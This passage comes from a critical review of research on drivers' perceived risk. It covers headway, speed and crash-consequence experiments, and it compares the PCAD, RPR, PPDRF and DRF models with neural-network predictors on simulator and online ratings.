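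These percentages hold for the simulator only. On American interstates, Treiterer and Nemeth (1970) found that nearly half of all headways were between one and two seconds, and more than a fifth were below one second. If the simulator thresholds applied there, most of those drivers would have felt at risk. Some may well have felt at risk and followed closely anyway because they were in a hurry. But Siebert and colleagues also cite evidence that distances seem more critical in simulators than on real roads. The finding that the threshold stays constant across speeds is therefore more likely to hold on real roads than the two-second value.

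The headway people choose depends heavily on the instructions. Lewis-Evans asked drivers to follow as closely as they comfortably could, and they kept a headway of about 1.7 seconds. Those who chose shorter headways reported more risk, which suggests that not all of them stopped at the point where they began to feel risk. In the 2014 experiment, Siebert and colleagues asked for the distance people would keep in real life, and the average headways were between 3 and 4 seconds.

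### Own speed on an empty road

When there is no other traffic, an experimenter can vary the subject vehicle's speed without also changing a gap or a closing speed. Lewis-Evans reports that Fuller did this by showing viewers videos of three roads, each at speeds that increased in steps of 5 mph. Felt risk rose steadily with speed, and a straight line accounted for 98% of its variation. Kinnear and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment with learners, inexperienced drivers and experienced drivers, and found a steady rise in all three groups.

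Both experiments started with the slowest speed, so people may have raised their rating at every step only because they could see the speed increasing. Lewis-Evans and Rothengatter (2009) therefore presented the speeds in random order. In a simulator with the speedometer covered, 47 students steered while the computer set the speed, which ranged from 20 to 100 km/h on a residential street and from 80 to 160 km/h on a dual carriageway.

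This time felt risk did not rise steadily with speed. Across the three slowest speeds on each road, a straight line accounted for none of the variation in felt risk, but it accounted for 51% from 50 km/h upwards on the street and 34% from 110 km/h upwards on the dual carriageway. The narrower range of the slow speeds cannot explain this difference. If felt risk had risen at the same rate throughout, with similar scatter, the line should have accounted for about 19% of the variation at the slow speeds on the street and 11% on the dual carriageway.

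The order of presentation may not explain the difference, however, because Fuller told Lewis-Evans that he had tried other orders with the same result. Averaging may explain more of it. The 98% figure probably describes group averages, since it is hardly possible for individual answers on a seven-point scale. If each person's felt risk starts to rise at a different driving speed, the average over many people can climb steadily even though no single person's does.

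The students also rated the risk at each speed after only watching the car drive itself down the road, and they gave higher ratings than they did after steering. Passengers in automated cars might, too, feel more at risk than drivers at the same speed. But the questions were worded differently. After watching, the students rated the risk they thought they would feel, whereas after steering they rated the risk they had felt.

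In another experiment, published in 2011, Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis accounted for individual differences by starting from each driver's preferred speed. Fifty-three people first drove for a minute on a winding rural road, without traffic, at the speed they found most comfortable. The computer then raised or lowered the speed by up to 30 km/h or left it unchanged, and the driver had to hold the resulting speed for a minute. At or below the preferred speed, average felt risk stayed within 0.4 points of the first rating. At 10 to 30 km/h above it, felt risk was 1.4 to 2.9 points higher.

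These numbers support a threshold better than the headway experiments do. The first 10 km/h above the preferred speed added at least a full point, and the next 20 km/h added at most about 1.5. A smooth curve that gradually steepens would instead rise fastest at the highest speeds. Below the preferred speed, there was still a slight upward trend rather than a flat line.

Drivers going 20 km/h slower than they liked felt hardly less at risk than at their preferred speed. This is a problem for the theories of Wilde and Fuller, in which people adjust their driving to keep risk or difficulty at a preferred level. Felt risk can prompt drivers to slow down but gives them little reason to speed up, so they must speed up for some other reason, such as wanting to reach their destination.

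Another part of the experiment supports Fuller's claim that the driver's capability matters. While holding the new speed, the drivers also did mental arithmetic, adding each number they heard to the one before it. At the preferred speed and below, the arithmetic raised felt risk by 1.3 to 1.7 points, about as much as driving 10 km/h too fast. Above the preferred speed, it added only about 0.6 points. The road, the car and the intended speed were the same with and without the arithmetic, so a model that uses only positions, velocities and accelerations would assign the same risk to both conditions, unless someone adjusted its parameters for a distracted driver.

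### Crash consequence

The speed experiments do not reveal why people feel more at risk when they go faster. They may expect to lose control more easily, or they may fear a worse crash. The two are hard to separate because the same change of speed affects both. If a car brakes with deceleration $b$ over a distance $d$ that is too short for it to stop, it hits the obstacle at

$$v_{impact} = \sqrt{v_s^2 - 2bd}$$

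A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 48 m. If it starts at 110 km/h and brakes equally hard from the same point, it is still travelling at 46 km/h after 48 m. With an obstacle just beyond that distance, the first car stops safely and the second has a serious crash. Higher speed therefore raises both the probability of a collision and its severity, and a driver who rates it as riskier could be responding to either.

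Siebert and colleagues kept the headway constant, which removes part of the problem but creates another, because crashes at different initial speeds can then have the same relative velocity at impact. Suppose that a driver follows at 0.5 seconds, the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver brakes equally hard one second later. The closing speed is then 8 m/s (29 km/h) until the cars collide, whether they were initially travelling at 50 or 150 km/h. The faster crash could still be worse, because the driver's car is travelling at 89 km/h at impact, compared with 39 km/h in the slower one. But the PDRF bases its crash energy on relative velocity, which is the same in both. The nearly constant ratings across speeds are therefore not good evidence that drivers ignore the consequences of a crash.

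Simulators add another difficulty because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Lewis-Evans cites research by Glendon and colleagues (1996) in which people driving a simulator said they cared about avoiding accidents but not about the consequences of one. Drivers in simulators still report feeling at risk. Lewis-Evans concludes that they are responding to the chance of failure, which would explain why their ratings of risk and difficulty are so similar. If so, simulator ratings could understate how much consequences matter on real roads.

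A direct test would keep the road, the gap and both vehicles' movements the same and change only what the driver might hit. For instance, drivers could approach a foam block and a concrete block of the same size and appearance, knowing each time which one it was. The DRF would predict a higher rating for the concrete if its cost map gave concrete a higher cost, whereas a model based only on the difficulty of avoiding the block would predict no difference. None of the experiments on closing speed, headway or own speed made such a comparison. They therefore give no independent support to the costs in the DRF, the crash energy in the PPDRF or PCAD's assumption that people feel more at risk at higher speed because a crash would be worse.

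## Simulator ratings and the comparison of four models

The experiments on closing speed, headway and own speed changed one factor at a time, whereas the Driver's Risk Field (DRF), the PPDRF and PCAD combine several. Researchers first compared these three models on ratings from two simulator studies, one in which obstacles suddenly appeared on an empty road and another in which cars merged and braked in front of an automated vehicle. The second study also produced a fourth model, the Regression Perceived Risk model (RPR), a formula fitted directly to that study's ratings.

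### Obstacles on an empty road

In their obstacle experiment, Kolekar and colleagues had eight people, aged 25 on average, drive at a constant 25 m/s along a straight road 7 m wide. From time to time a low beam, 25 cm wide and 15 m long, appeared at one of seven distances between 25 and 175 m ahead and one of eleven positions across the road. Each driver met each of the 77 combinations four times. Only the seven on the centre line were in the car's path. In the other 70, the car would have missed the beam by 0.2 to 1.0 m without any steering, but the drivers did not know this.

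As soon as a beam appeared, drivers called out a number, on a scale of their own choosing, for how much steering seemed necessary at that moment. The simulator recorded the largest steering angle in the following second. The numbers and the steering angles correlated well, at 0.86 on average, and both were lower when the beam was further ahead or further to the side. All eight drivers responded to some beams that the car would have missed.

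Ratings fell with distance to the side along a bell curve (R² = 0.77) and with distance ahead along a power law (R² = 0.86), where R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. For most drivers, the field was shaped like an hourglass, wide near the car, narrower in the middle and wide again far away. Kolekar and colleagues had expected it only to widen with distance. They suspect that a beam appearing 25 m ahead startled people into steering before they had worked out where it was. The DRF's equations leave out the widening near the car, but startle may also have raised the ratings that researchers later used to fit the models.

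A bigger problem is that the experiment did not ask anyone to rate risk. Kolekar and colleagues assume that drivers respond in proportion to the risk they perceive, and He and colleagues treat the numbers as risk ratings. This may matter little if Fuller is right that people feel risk when driving becomes difficult. But it favors PCAD, which calculates how much a driver would have to change the car's velocity, because for a narrow obstacle nearly all of that change is steering. A good fit to these numbers is stronger evidence that PCAD predicts how much steering people think they need than that it predicts how much risk they feel.

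### Cars that merge and brake

In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) had 25 people aged 24 to 76 supervise a simulated Level 2 car on a motorway at 100 km/h. Another car came up a slip road, overtook and merged 5, 15 or 25 m ahead. At that moment the next car in the lane braked at 2, 5 or 8 m/s², down to 60 km/h, and the merging car braked with it. The three distances and three braking rates made nine events, and a tenth had hard braking at 25 m without a merge. Everyone went through all ten events twice, in random order, and rated the danger from 0 to 10 after each one.

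He and colleagues left out three people whose car had come within almost no distance of the car ahead, as well as 12 outlying ratings. This left 428 ratings but removed some of the most frightening experiences. They then added predictors one at a time, as long as each improved the fit, and arrived at the RPR:

$$R_{RPR} = 9.384 - 2.473 \ln g_{min} - 0.201\, a_n - 0.038\, Y + 0.470\, F$$

Here $g_{min}$ is the smallest gap during the event in metres, and $a_n$ is the strongest braking of the car ahead, written as a negative acceleration. $Y$ is the number of years the driver has held a licence, and $F$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. For a man with 19 years of driving who comes within 10 m of a car braking at 8 m/s², the formula gives

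$$9.384 - 5.694 + 1.608 - 0.722 \approx 4.6$$

If the gap shrinks to 5 m instead, the rating rises to 6.3. If the car ahead brakes at only 2 m/s², the rating falls to 3.4. Going from gentle to hard braking therefore adds about as much predicted risk as coming within 6 m instead of 10 m.

Hard braking felt no more dangerous after a merge than without one. This suggests that a cut-in alarms people because it creates a short gap, but the experiment compared the two conditions only at the longest gap, 25 m, where a merge is least intrusive.

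Drivers may still respond to closing speed, time to collision and headway, even though the formula omits them. All vehicles began at about the same speed, so the shortest gap, time to collision and headway were closely related, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between their logarithms. When He and colleagues replaced the gap with either of the other two, the fit was only slightly worse. Kondoh's experiments are much better evidence on which of these quantities matters because they varied gap and closing speed separately.

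The RPR accounts for 94% of the variation in the average ratings of the 20 events, but only 49% of the variation in single ratings. Averaging removes the differences between people, so the 94% describes how well the formula ranks events, and the 49% describes how well it predicts one person's rating. He and colleagues also tested the formula on five further drives, three of them by earlier participants, and it accounted for 36% of the variation in single ratings.

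### Differences between drivers

According to the RPR, ten more years of driving lower a rating by about 0.4 points. He et al. conclude that experienced drivers are less sensitive to risk. But years of driving and age were correlated at 0.96 in their sample, and age predicted the ratings almost as well, so age could equally explain the effect.

The difference between women and men is even less certain. Only six of the 25 participants were women. The estimated difference is 0.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.87), and it is no longer significant when age replaces years of driving. Adding gender to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 48.1% to 48.7%. The regression treats the 428 ratings as independent, although they came from 22 people, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

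He and colleagues also fitted the formula to each person separately. In these fits, the ratings of women and of people with more experience of driving automation depended on the gap but not on braking. But with at most 20 ratings per person, a small effect of braking would be easy to miss.

The obstacle experiment is better suited to studying individuals, since every driver completed 308 trials. Chen and colleagues fitted their PODAR model to each of the eight drivers. On average, the model accounted for 93% of the variation in steering and 88% of the variation in ratings. The drivers differed most in how they treated obstacles to the side. In the fits to steering, an obstacle half a metre outside the car's path kept 65% of its weight for one driver and 16% for another. They differed less in how they discounted time, with a collision one second away keeping 24% to 46% of its weight.

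Drivers' spoken risk ratings could also differ from their steering. For the sixth driver, an obstacle half a metre to the side kept about 3% of its weight in the ratings but 50% in the steering. The fourth driver showed the opposite pattern at 30 of the 77 positions, giving a rating above zero without steering noticeably within a second. A planner adjusted to such a driver's ratings would keep different distances than one adjusted to their steering.

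Chen and colleagues interpret one of the four parameters as a driver's sensitivity to collision damage. This interpretation seems too specific, because the parameter only multiplies the output. A person who habitually turns the wheel hard would get a high value without thinking a crash would be worse.

### Signals from the eyes, heart and brain

When He and colleagues averaged over people, pupil size and continuously reported risk rose and fell together in 18 of the 20 merging and braking events. For individuals, however, the correlation between how far their pupils widened and their peak rating was only 0.03 across 397 events. The correlation between the rise in heart rate and perceived risk was only 0.17, even across the averages of the 20 events. A car therefore could not use either signal to determine how alarmed a particular driver was.

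Perello-March, Burns and colleagues, in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead and measures oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, an indirect sign of brain activity. Their 18 participants sat in a simulated car that needed no supervision, so their role was closer to a passenger's than to a Level 2 driver's. The car drove through suburbs and a rainy city centre for several minutes. Then a lorry came out of a side road at 60 mph, and the car swerved into a garden fence.

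During this event, oxygen levels in several areas at the front of the brain were 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations above their resting level. Afterwards, participants gave the accident a median risk rating of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3 for the drive as a whole. (They also trusted automated vehicles slightly more than before, despite the fence.)

Perello-March and colleagues infer that the participants were weighing both the likelihood and the severity of a crash. The measurements can't support such a specific conclusion, because the same brain areas are active in attention, emotion and many other processes. The accident also came last for every participant. The analysis compared it with rest before and after the drive, not with the ordinary driving that led up to it, and surprise alone could explain much of the difference.

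The same paper cites a video experiment by Borowsky and Oron-Gilad (2013) in which drivers gave more weight to the likelihood of a crash in real time and more to its severity in hindsight. Drivers in the merging experiment rated each event after it was over, so their ratings may reflect severity more than their feelings at the time did.

The continuous ratings could in principle have avoided this problem. In 2022, He and colleagues considered them accurate because the average peaks correlated at 0.98 with the ratings given afterwards. By 2024, He and colleagues had noticed that people pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern regardless of the risk at that moment, so they judged the timing unreliable and did not report how well the models predicted it. All four models can produce a curve of risk over time, but the comparison tests only the curve's height.

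### Four models on the same ratings

He and colleagues fitted PCAD, the RPR, the PPDRF and the DRF separately to each set of ratings. For this they reduced the RPR to a formula that can be evaluated at any moment:

$$R_{RPR}(t) = C_0 + C_1 \ln g(t) + C_2\, a_n(t)$$

In the merging events, the fitted values were 12.10, −3.70 and −0.36. The formula gives a risk of 0.2 for a car 30 m ahead that brakes at 2 m/s², whether the subject vehicle is closing in at 30 km/h or not closing in at all.

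He and colleagues rescaled each model's outputs to run from 0 to 10. They did the same with the ratings from the obstacle experiment, separately for each driver, because one driver had used numbers up to 4 and another up to 100. Some such step was unavoidable, but it makes a driver who was never very worried look the same as one who was badly frightened.

Their main measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE), which compares the predictions $\hat y_k$ with the $K$ single ratings $y_k$:

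$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat y_k - y_k)^2}$$

The adjusted R² is calculated from the average rating of each type of event and includes a small penalty for extra parameters. The detection rate is the share of rated events for which a model's output is above zero.

| Measure | PCAD | RPR | PPDRF | DRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: RMSE | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Merging: adjusted R² | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
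| Merging: detection rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging: computing time per step | 2.8 ms | 0.0002 ms | 6.1 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Obstacles: RMSE | 2.27 | 3.20 | 3.34 | 2.17 |
| Obstacles: adjusted R² | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Obstacles: detection rate | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacles: computing time per step | 6.7 ms | 0.0002 ms | 0.01 ms | 1.2 ms |

PCAD is the only model that does well in both experiments. The RPR and the DRF each have the smallest error on the ratings their developers used to build them. The RPR fails on the obstacles because it covers only objects directly ahead, which here are seven of the 77 positions (9%).

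He and colleagues see PCAD's success as support for its theory that drivers respond to difficulty rather than estimate probabilities. The merging results don't favour either theory, since the PPDRF multiplies a probability by crash energy and reaches the same R² of 0.90. The PPDRF does much worse on the obstacles, but there it uses a simple exponential term with no predicted movement. The obstacle ratings also came from a question about steering, which suits PCAD.

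The errors are large for a scale of 0 to 10. The 2022 regression provides a rough benchmark. Its RMSE of 1.78 and R² of 0.49 imply that single ratings in the merging experiment had a standard deviation of about 2.5, so predicting the overall average for every event would give an RMSE of about 2.5. PCAD and the RPR are slightly better than that, and the DRF and the PPDRF are slightly worse. People rate the same event differently, so even a perfect prediction of each event's average would leave an RMSE of roughly 1.9. Stretching the outputs to the full scale probably added to the error. These models are much better at ranking types of events than at predicting one person's rating. A neural network later fitted ratings better than such formulas.

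The detection rate is a weak measure of a model's quality. The PPDRF's term for fixed objects never falls below a thousandth of the crash energy, so the model detects every obstacle automatically. Neither experiment included harmless situations in which a model could have raised a false alarm, and a model that always gave the same positive number would also score 100%.

Computing time matters more in practice. A planner that compared 100 possible paths at 20 moments each would need 2,000 evaluations. On the computer that He and colleagues used, PCAD would take 5.6 seconds to do these and the RPR less than a millisecond. PCAD is slow because it searches a grid of velocities, so a better search method could make it much faster.

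### Using one experiment's parameters in the other

PCAD had seven adjustable parameters in the merging events, where the adjusted R² rests on only 18 averages. With so much freedom, a model can fit well by chance. He and colleagues checked this by taking the parameters fitted in one experiment and predicting the ratings in the other:

| Measure | PCAD | RPR | PPDRF | DRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, obstacle parameters: adjusted R² | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
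| Merging, obstacle parameters: RMSE | 2.37 | 7.72 | 4.86 | 5.14 |
| Obstacles, merging parameters: adjusted R² | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Obstacles, merging parameters: RMSE | 2.28 | 3.20 | 3.48 | 3.19 |

PCAD's errors hardly increase, which is the best evidence for it in the comparison. The RPR's result for merging shows why R² should be reported with an error measure. The formula still ranks the events nearly correctly, but its constant is now 20.7 instead of 12.1, so its predictions are far too high.

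The DRF fails because the long look-ahead time from the obstacle fit stretches its field to about 226 m at 100 km/h. The field's height therefore falls by only 17% between gaps of 5 m and 25 m, so the model gives similar risk values for all the merging events.

The test of the PPDRF was hardly fair. Its computing times were swapped between the two experiments, which indicates that He and colleagues carried over the whole formula along with its parameters. If so, they used the term for fixed objects to predict ratings of moving cars, and the term for moving cars to predict responses to fixed objects.

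PCAD's parameters look less stable than its predictions. In the merging fit, uncertainty adds about 4 m/s to the closing speed, nearly all of it from the neighbouring car. In the obstacle fit, it adds about 5 m/s, all of it from the subject vehicle, since the obstacles could not move. For an object straight ahead, PCAD depends only on the sum of the two vehicles' contributions, which is similar in both fits, so the ratings can't show whose movements the drivers were unsure about. The obstacle fit is also hard to take literally, because it implies that drivers allowed for random changes in their own forward speed with a spread of 6.6 m/s, although the simulator held that speed constant.

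### Factors that the ratings could not test

He and colleagues describe PCAD as using every factor on their list, from relative velocity to curved lanes. A good fit supports a factor only if the experiment varied it, and varied it separately from the others:

| Factor | Merging and braking cars | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5, 15 or 25 m at the merge | 25 to 175 m ahead, up to 2 m to the side |
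| Relative velocity | Changed along with gap and braking | Always 25 m/s |
| Acceleration | Braking at 2, 5 or 8 m/s² | None |
| Own speed | Always 100 km/h at the start | Always 25 m/s |
| Crash consequence | One type of vehicle | Identical obstacles |
| Motion uncertainty | Not varied separately | Not varied |
| Curved lanes | None | None |

Motion uncertainty appears to have the clearest support. When He and colleagues removed it from PCAD, the adjusted R² fell from 0.90 to 0.58 for merging and from 0.90 to 0.81 for the obstacles. They conclude that a model must include uncertainty to represent perceived risk accurately. But the merging car had just overtaken the subject vehicle, so the gap between them was not yet shrinking, and without uncertainty PCAD gives no risk until the braking begins. The drop to 0.58 therefore shows that the model must include some term that raises risk at short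 gaps, but that term need not be uncertainty. One could test uncertainty in particular by replacing it with a simple function of the gap and checking whether the fit worsens.

The RPR and PCAD give contradictory results for braking. In the RPR, braking by the car ahead raises perceived risk directly. In PCAD, the anticipation time fitted to these events is close to zero, so braking affects perceived risk almost entirely through the gap and the closing speed. Both models have an R² of 0.90 on the same events. Drivers rated hard braking as more dangerous, but the ratings do not show whether they responded to the deceleration itself or to its effects on the gap and the closing speed.

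The comparison was even less able to reveal an effect of the subject vehicle's own speed. He and colleagues report that any exponent between 0 and 2.5 in PCAD's speed weight gives an R² between 0.80 and 0.90 for merging. For the obstacles they set the exponent to 0, which removes speed from the weight. The highest R² values in the comparison are thus compatible with drivers caring about their own speed a great deal or not at all.

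## Large online rating studies and learned predictors

Researchers could use the simulator ratings, which came from 33 people, to test how high perceived risk rose during an event, but not when it rose. To study the timing, *Reading minds on the road* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved the experiment online, where thousands of people could rate the same events piece by piece. The 2026 revision, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, uses the same ratings but a new method to turn them into curves over time. Both versions train neural networks, which learn from examples instead of using a formula chosen in advance, to predict perceived risk from the cars' movements.

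### Ratings from 2,164 people

The participants were 2,164 licensed drivers with an average age of 31, nearly two thirds of them from Portugal, Poland and Italy. They watched simulated motorway videos from an automated car. The 105 events were of four types:

- The car ahead brakes hard (27 events).
- Another car merges in front and then brakes hard (27 events).
- A car in the next lane moves over, sometimes pausing halfway for six seconds and then either finishing the lane change or going back (24 events).
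- The subject vehicle itself merges into dense traffic and has to brake (27 events).

Each group of 27 combines three initial gaps (5, 15 and 25 m), three cruising speeds (80, 100 and 120 km/h) and three braking rates (2, 5 and 8 m/s²). He and colleagues cut every event into six-second clips. After each clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment on a slider from 0 to 10.

The experimenters varied gap, speed and braking independently, so the effects of each can be compared from the raw ratings without a model. When the car ahead braked, the initial gap accounted for 32% of the variation that the other settings left unexplained. The figure was 17% when another car merged and 14% when the subject vehicle merged. Cruising speed never accounted for more than 2.3%, and braking rate never more than 0.6%. These percentages understate the effect of braking because they cover all five clips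 of an event, and the car ahead brakes in only part of it.

The gaps were also very short, equivalent to headways of 0.15 to 1.1 seconds at these speeds, whereas people in Siebert and colleagues' simulator began to feel at risk at about 1.9 seconds. These data are therefore much more informative about alarming situations than about ordinary following.

Each person rated 84 clips, for about 182,000 ratings in total. He et al. kept 141,628 of them, dropping a person's ratings for an event if they correlated at less than 0.3 with the average ratings for the same clips. This removes people who were not paying attention, but someone who calmly rated every clip 1 has no correlation with the average either. The check probably removed some calm participants too, so the remaining ratings make people look more alike than they are.

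### From one rating per clip to a curve

A 30-second event has five ratings, from which He and colleagues infer a curve with 300 values, ten per second. In the 2025 version, they placed each rating at the moment when the clip looked most dangerous and drew a smooth line through these points. The revision instead builds the curve from pulses, each tied to a scripted manoeuvre such as the start of a lane change or of braking:

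$$r(t) = b(t) + F\big(w_1 k_1(t-\tau_1),\; w_2 k_2(t-\tau_2),\; \dots\big)$$

Here $b(t)$ is a slowly changing baseline, $\tau_i$ is the time of a manoeuvre and $w_i$ is the height of its pulse. $F$ combines the pulses, usually by taking approximately the largest, so that two overlapping pulses do not add up to an impossible peak. Each pulse $k_i$ has the shape of a gamma curve, which rises quickly and fades slowly:

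$$k(t) = c\, t^{\kappa-1} e^{-t/\lambda}$$

The constant $c$ makes the peak equal to 1, and $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ set the pulse's timing. If $\kappa$ were 3 and $\lambda$ one second, the pulse would peak two seconds after the manoeuvre began and fall to 31% of its peak by the five-second mark. Physiologists use similar curves to model how skin sweats after a fright.

A computer then adjusts the pulse heights and the baseline until the curve's peak within each clip roughly matches that clip's rating. The curve's height therefore depends on the participants' ratings, but its timing is largely set by the script. The pulse shape comes from the continuous ratings that drivers gave with a pressure sensor in the merging experiment.

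### Can the timing be trusted?

To check the method, He and colleagues applied it to nine simulator events they had not used to set the pulse shapes. They reduced each event to a few ratings, reconstructed the curve and compared it with the one drivers produced with the sensor. The average error (RMSE) was 0.29 points on the ten-point scale, and the rank correlation, which measures whether two curves rise and fall in the same order, was 0.72. The simulator study showed ten kinds of event twice each, so some of the nine may have been repeats of events that helped to set the shapes.

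The larger problem is with the sensor recordings. He, Happee and Wang (2023) had already called their timing unreliable because drivers pressed in a fixed pattern, but the 2026 revision uses them as evidence of how quickly perceived risk rises and fades, without mentioning this warning. If drivers did press in a fixed pattern, a method that assumes a fixed pulse would reproduce their curves well even if their feelings changed differently. The small error therefore shows that the method can recover how people use the sensor, but it is weaker evidence about when they feel at risk.

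Pupil and heart signals provide a check on the curve's timing that is independent of how drivers pressed, but the typical lead of 0.4 seconds for the pupil and lag of 2.5 seconds for the heart are uncertain. When He and colleagues compared each match with those from randomly shifted curves, only four of the nine pupil signals and three of the nine heart signals matched better than chance. In those three events, the heart signal coincided with the curve twice and led it by 1.1 seconds once, so the 2.5-second lag comes from events in which the match may be accidental. The signals support the curve's timing in some events, but they don't establish that the pupil regularly responds before the feeling of risk and the heart after it.

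### Brief peaks and sustained risk

If the curves are roughly right, they can distinguish a brief fright from lasting unease that received the same rating. He and colleagues measure the difference with an index that compares the average of the curve with the average of its square, after subtracting the lowest value in the clip:

$$F_d = \frac{\left(\overline{r}\right)^2}{\overline{r^2}}$$

For a curve that is either on or off, $F_d$ is the share of the clip during which it is on, so a one-second peak in a six-second clip gives 0.17. Among clips in which risk changed, the median $F_d$ was 0.44 when the subject vehicle merged, 0.49 when another car merged and braked, 0.63 for hard braking alone, and 0.64 for lane changes. Risk was therefore concentrated in a shorter part of the clip in the merging events.

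A designer could use this distinction, since passengers may tolerate a short fright better or worse than long unease. But the index depends directly on the width of the pulses, which the participants' ratings did not determine. Asking people to report when their unease begins and ends would be a more direct test.

### Predicting events the network has not seen

In the revision, a single neural network predicts the average curve for all four types of event. Its inputs are the current value and five-second average of 18 quantities, including gaps, speeds, accelerations and the braking needed to avoid a crash. He and colleagues divided the events into four groups, trained the network on three and tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They fitted the PCAD model and the Driver's Risk Field (DRF) to the same training events.

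The network's average error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the DRF. Averaging the published results for individual events gives the same figure for the network but 1.72 and 2.05 for the two formulas, which does not change the ranking. By type of event, the averages are:

| Type of event | RMSE: network | RMSE: PCAD | RMSE: DRF | Correlation: network | Correlation: PCAD | Correlation: DRF |
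|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 0.41 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Another car merges and brakes | 0.36 | 1.63 | 2.15 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Lane changes | 0.59 | 1.90 | 2.29 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Subject vehicle merges | 0.67 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.61 |

The correlations measure whether a model's curve rises and falls with the inferred curve, regardless of their levels. The DRF correlates better than PCAD in three of the four types, although its errors are larger. PCAD doesn't follow the inferred curve at all when the subject vehicle merges.

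Part of the formulas' error arises because the fitting procedure did not add a constant to either one. People rarely report zero risk in these videos. In every type of event, the inferred curve is above 1.8 for at least two thirds of the time, but PCAD gives zero whenever it finds no collision course. Adding a constant might have removed much of the formulas' error.

The formulas also had a weaker fitting procedure, a random search through 500 parameter combinations. In one of the four rounds, the search produced a DRF whose field ends about 4 m ahead of the car at 100 km/h, compared with 46 to 55 m in the other three. The network has about a million parameters, PCAD has seven, and the DRF has four plus a scaling factor. The network's success on unseen events shows that it did not merely memorise the training curves.

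However, in three of the four event types, the events form a grid of gaps, speeds and braking rates, so an unseen event often differs from a training event in only one setting. A harder test was to train the network on three types of event and apply it to the fourth. Its predictions, averaged over moments with similar inferred risk, were then off by 0.45 to 0.97 points. Adding ten events of the new type to the training data reduced the error to between 0.09 and 0.35 points. Such a network would probably need new ratings for roads and manoeuvres absent from its training data.

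It is also unclear whether the tested network could run in a moving car. The supplement describes the five-second averages as covering the past in one part and as centred on the present in another. A centred average would include the next 2.5 seconds, which a car can only predict.

### Dividing a prediction among its causes

Inspecting a network's million parameters does not show why it predicts a high risk, so He and colleagues used Shapley values. This method from game theory divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the network's inputs, or cues, and the result is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

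Suppose a model with two cues predicts an average risk of 2.5. Knowing only that the gap is short raises the prediction to 4.0, and knowing only that the cars are closing fast raises it to 3.5. Knowing both raises it to 6.0. The short gap adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.0. For the closing speed, the two figures are 1.0 and 2.0, which average 1.5. Together the values account for the whole increase of 3.5. With more cues, the method averages over every possible order:

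$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all cues, $S$ is a set that leaves out cue $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction from the cues in $S$ alone.

He and colleagues divided the cues into conflict cues, which include relative velocity, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash, and stability cues, which include spacing and speed. At medium levels of risk, conflict cues accounted for 58% of the total attribution while risk was rising and 43% while it was stable. As risk fell, spacing and speed became more important again. They interpret this as a change in which cues matter during an event.

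Ten of the 18 quantities are conflict cues, so they would have a 56% share if all quantities contributed equally. Their 58% share while risk rises is close to that, so it doesn't mean that closing and braking dominate. Their 43% share when little is changing is more notable because it is below an equal share.

Even this does not require the network, or a driver, to change how it weighs the cues. In a model that simply adds up independent cues with fixed weights $w_i$, the Shapley value of a cue is

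$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is its present value and $\bar{x}_i$ its average. When a car follows another steadily, the closing speed is zero and contributes little. When the car ahead brakes, the closing speed grows and so does its share, although its weight has stayed the same.

The way the curves are built strengthens this pattern, because the pulses start at scripted manoeuvres, when closing speed and braking also change most. A network trained on such curves will learn to associate these cues with rising risk. The labels are also relative to the type of event. "High" risk starts at 2.3 points out of 10 when another car merges and brakes, and at 3.6 in the lane changes.

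He and colleagues also report that attribution becomes slightly more concentrated on a few cues as risk increases, and that this holds within most events of every type. Their results for individual events only partly support this. Attribution became more concentrated in 25 of the 27 events in which another car merged and braked, but more spread out in 16 of the 27 events with hard braking alone and in more than half of the lane changes.

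### What the attributions say about the six factors

Shapley values describe which inputs a network uses to reproduce a curve. If two inputs carry the same information, the network may rely on either, regardless of which one people notice. Shapley values are therefore weaker evidence about people than the ratings from events in which the experimenters changed one setting at a time.

Relative velocity and acceleration both have some support, because cues of each kind help predict rising risk. But the two change together when a car brakes, so the attributions cannot separate their effects any better than the simulator ratings could.

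Participants reported more risk at higher cruising speeds, so the ratings as well as the attributions support an effect of the subject vehicle's own speed. However, the initial gap in metres was the same at all speeds, so the shorter time headways at higher speeds could explain the effect. When He and colleagues refitted PCAD, the exponent of its speed weight was between 0.17 and 0.58, so going from 80 to 120 km/h raises the predicted risk by 7% to 27% if the difficulty of avoiding a crash stays the same.

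The evidence that motion uncertainty affects perceived risk is less convincing than the 2025 version suggests. In that version, He and colleagues concluded that sudden, unpredictable manoeuvres at very short distances were the strongest triggers of perceived risk. They based this conclusion on an input, the braking that would be needed if the other car behaved as PCAD's uncertainty term assumes. This input is calculated from the vehicles' positions and velocities, so it contains no separate information about how unpredictable the other driver seemed. They acknowledge that it is neither a measure of actual uncertainty nor a rating of it.

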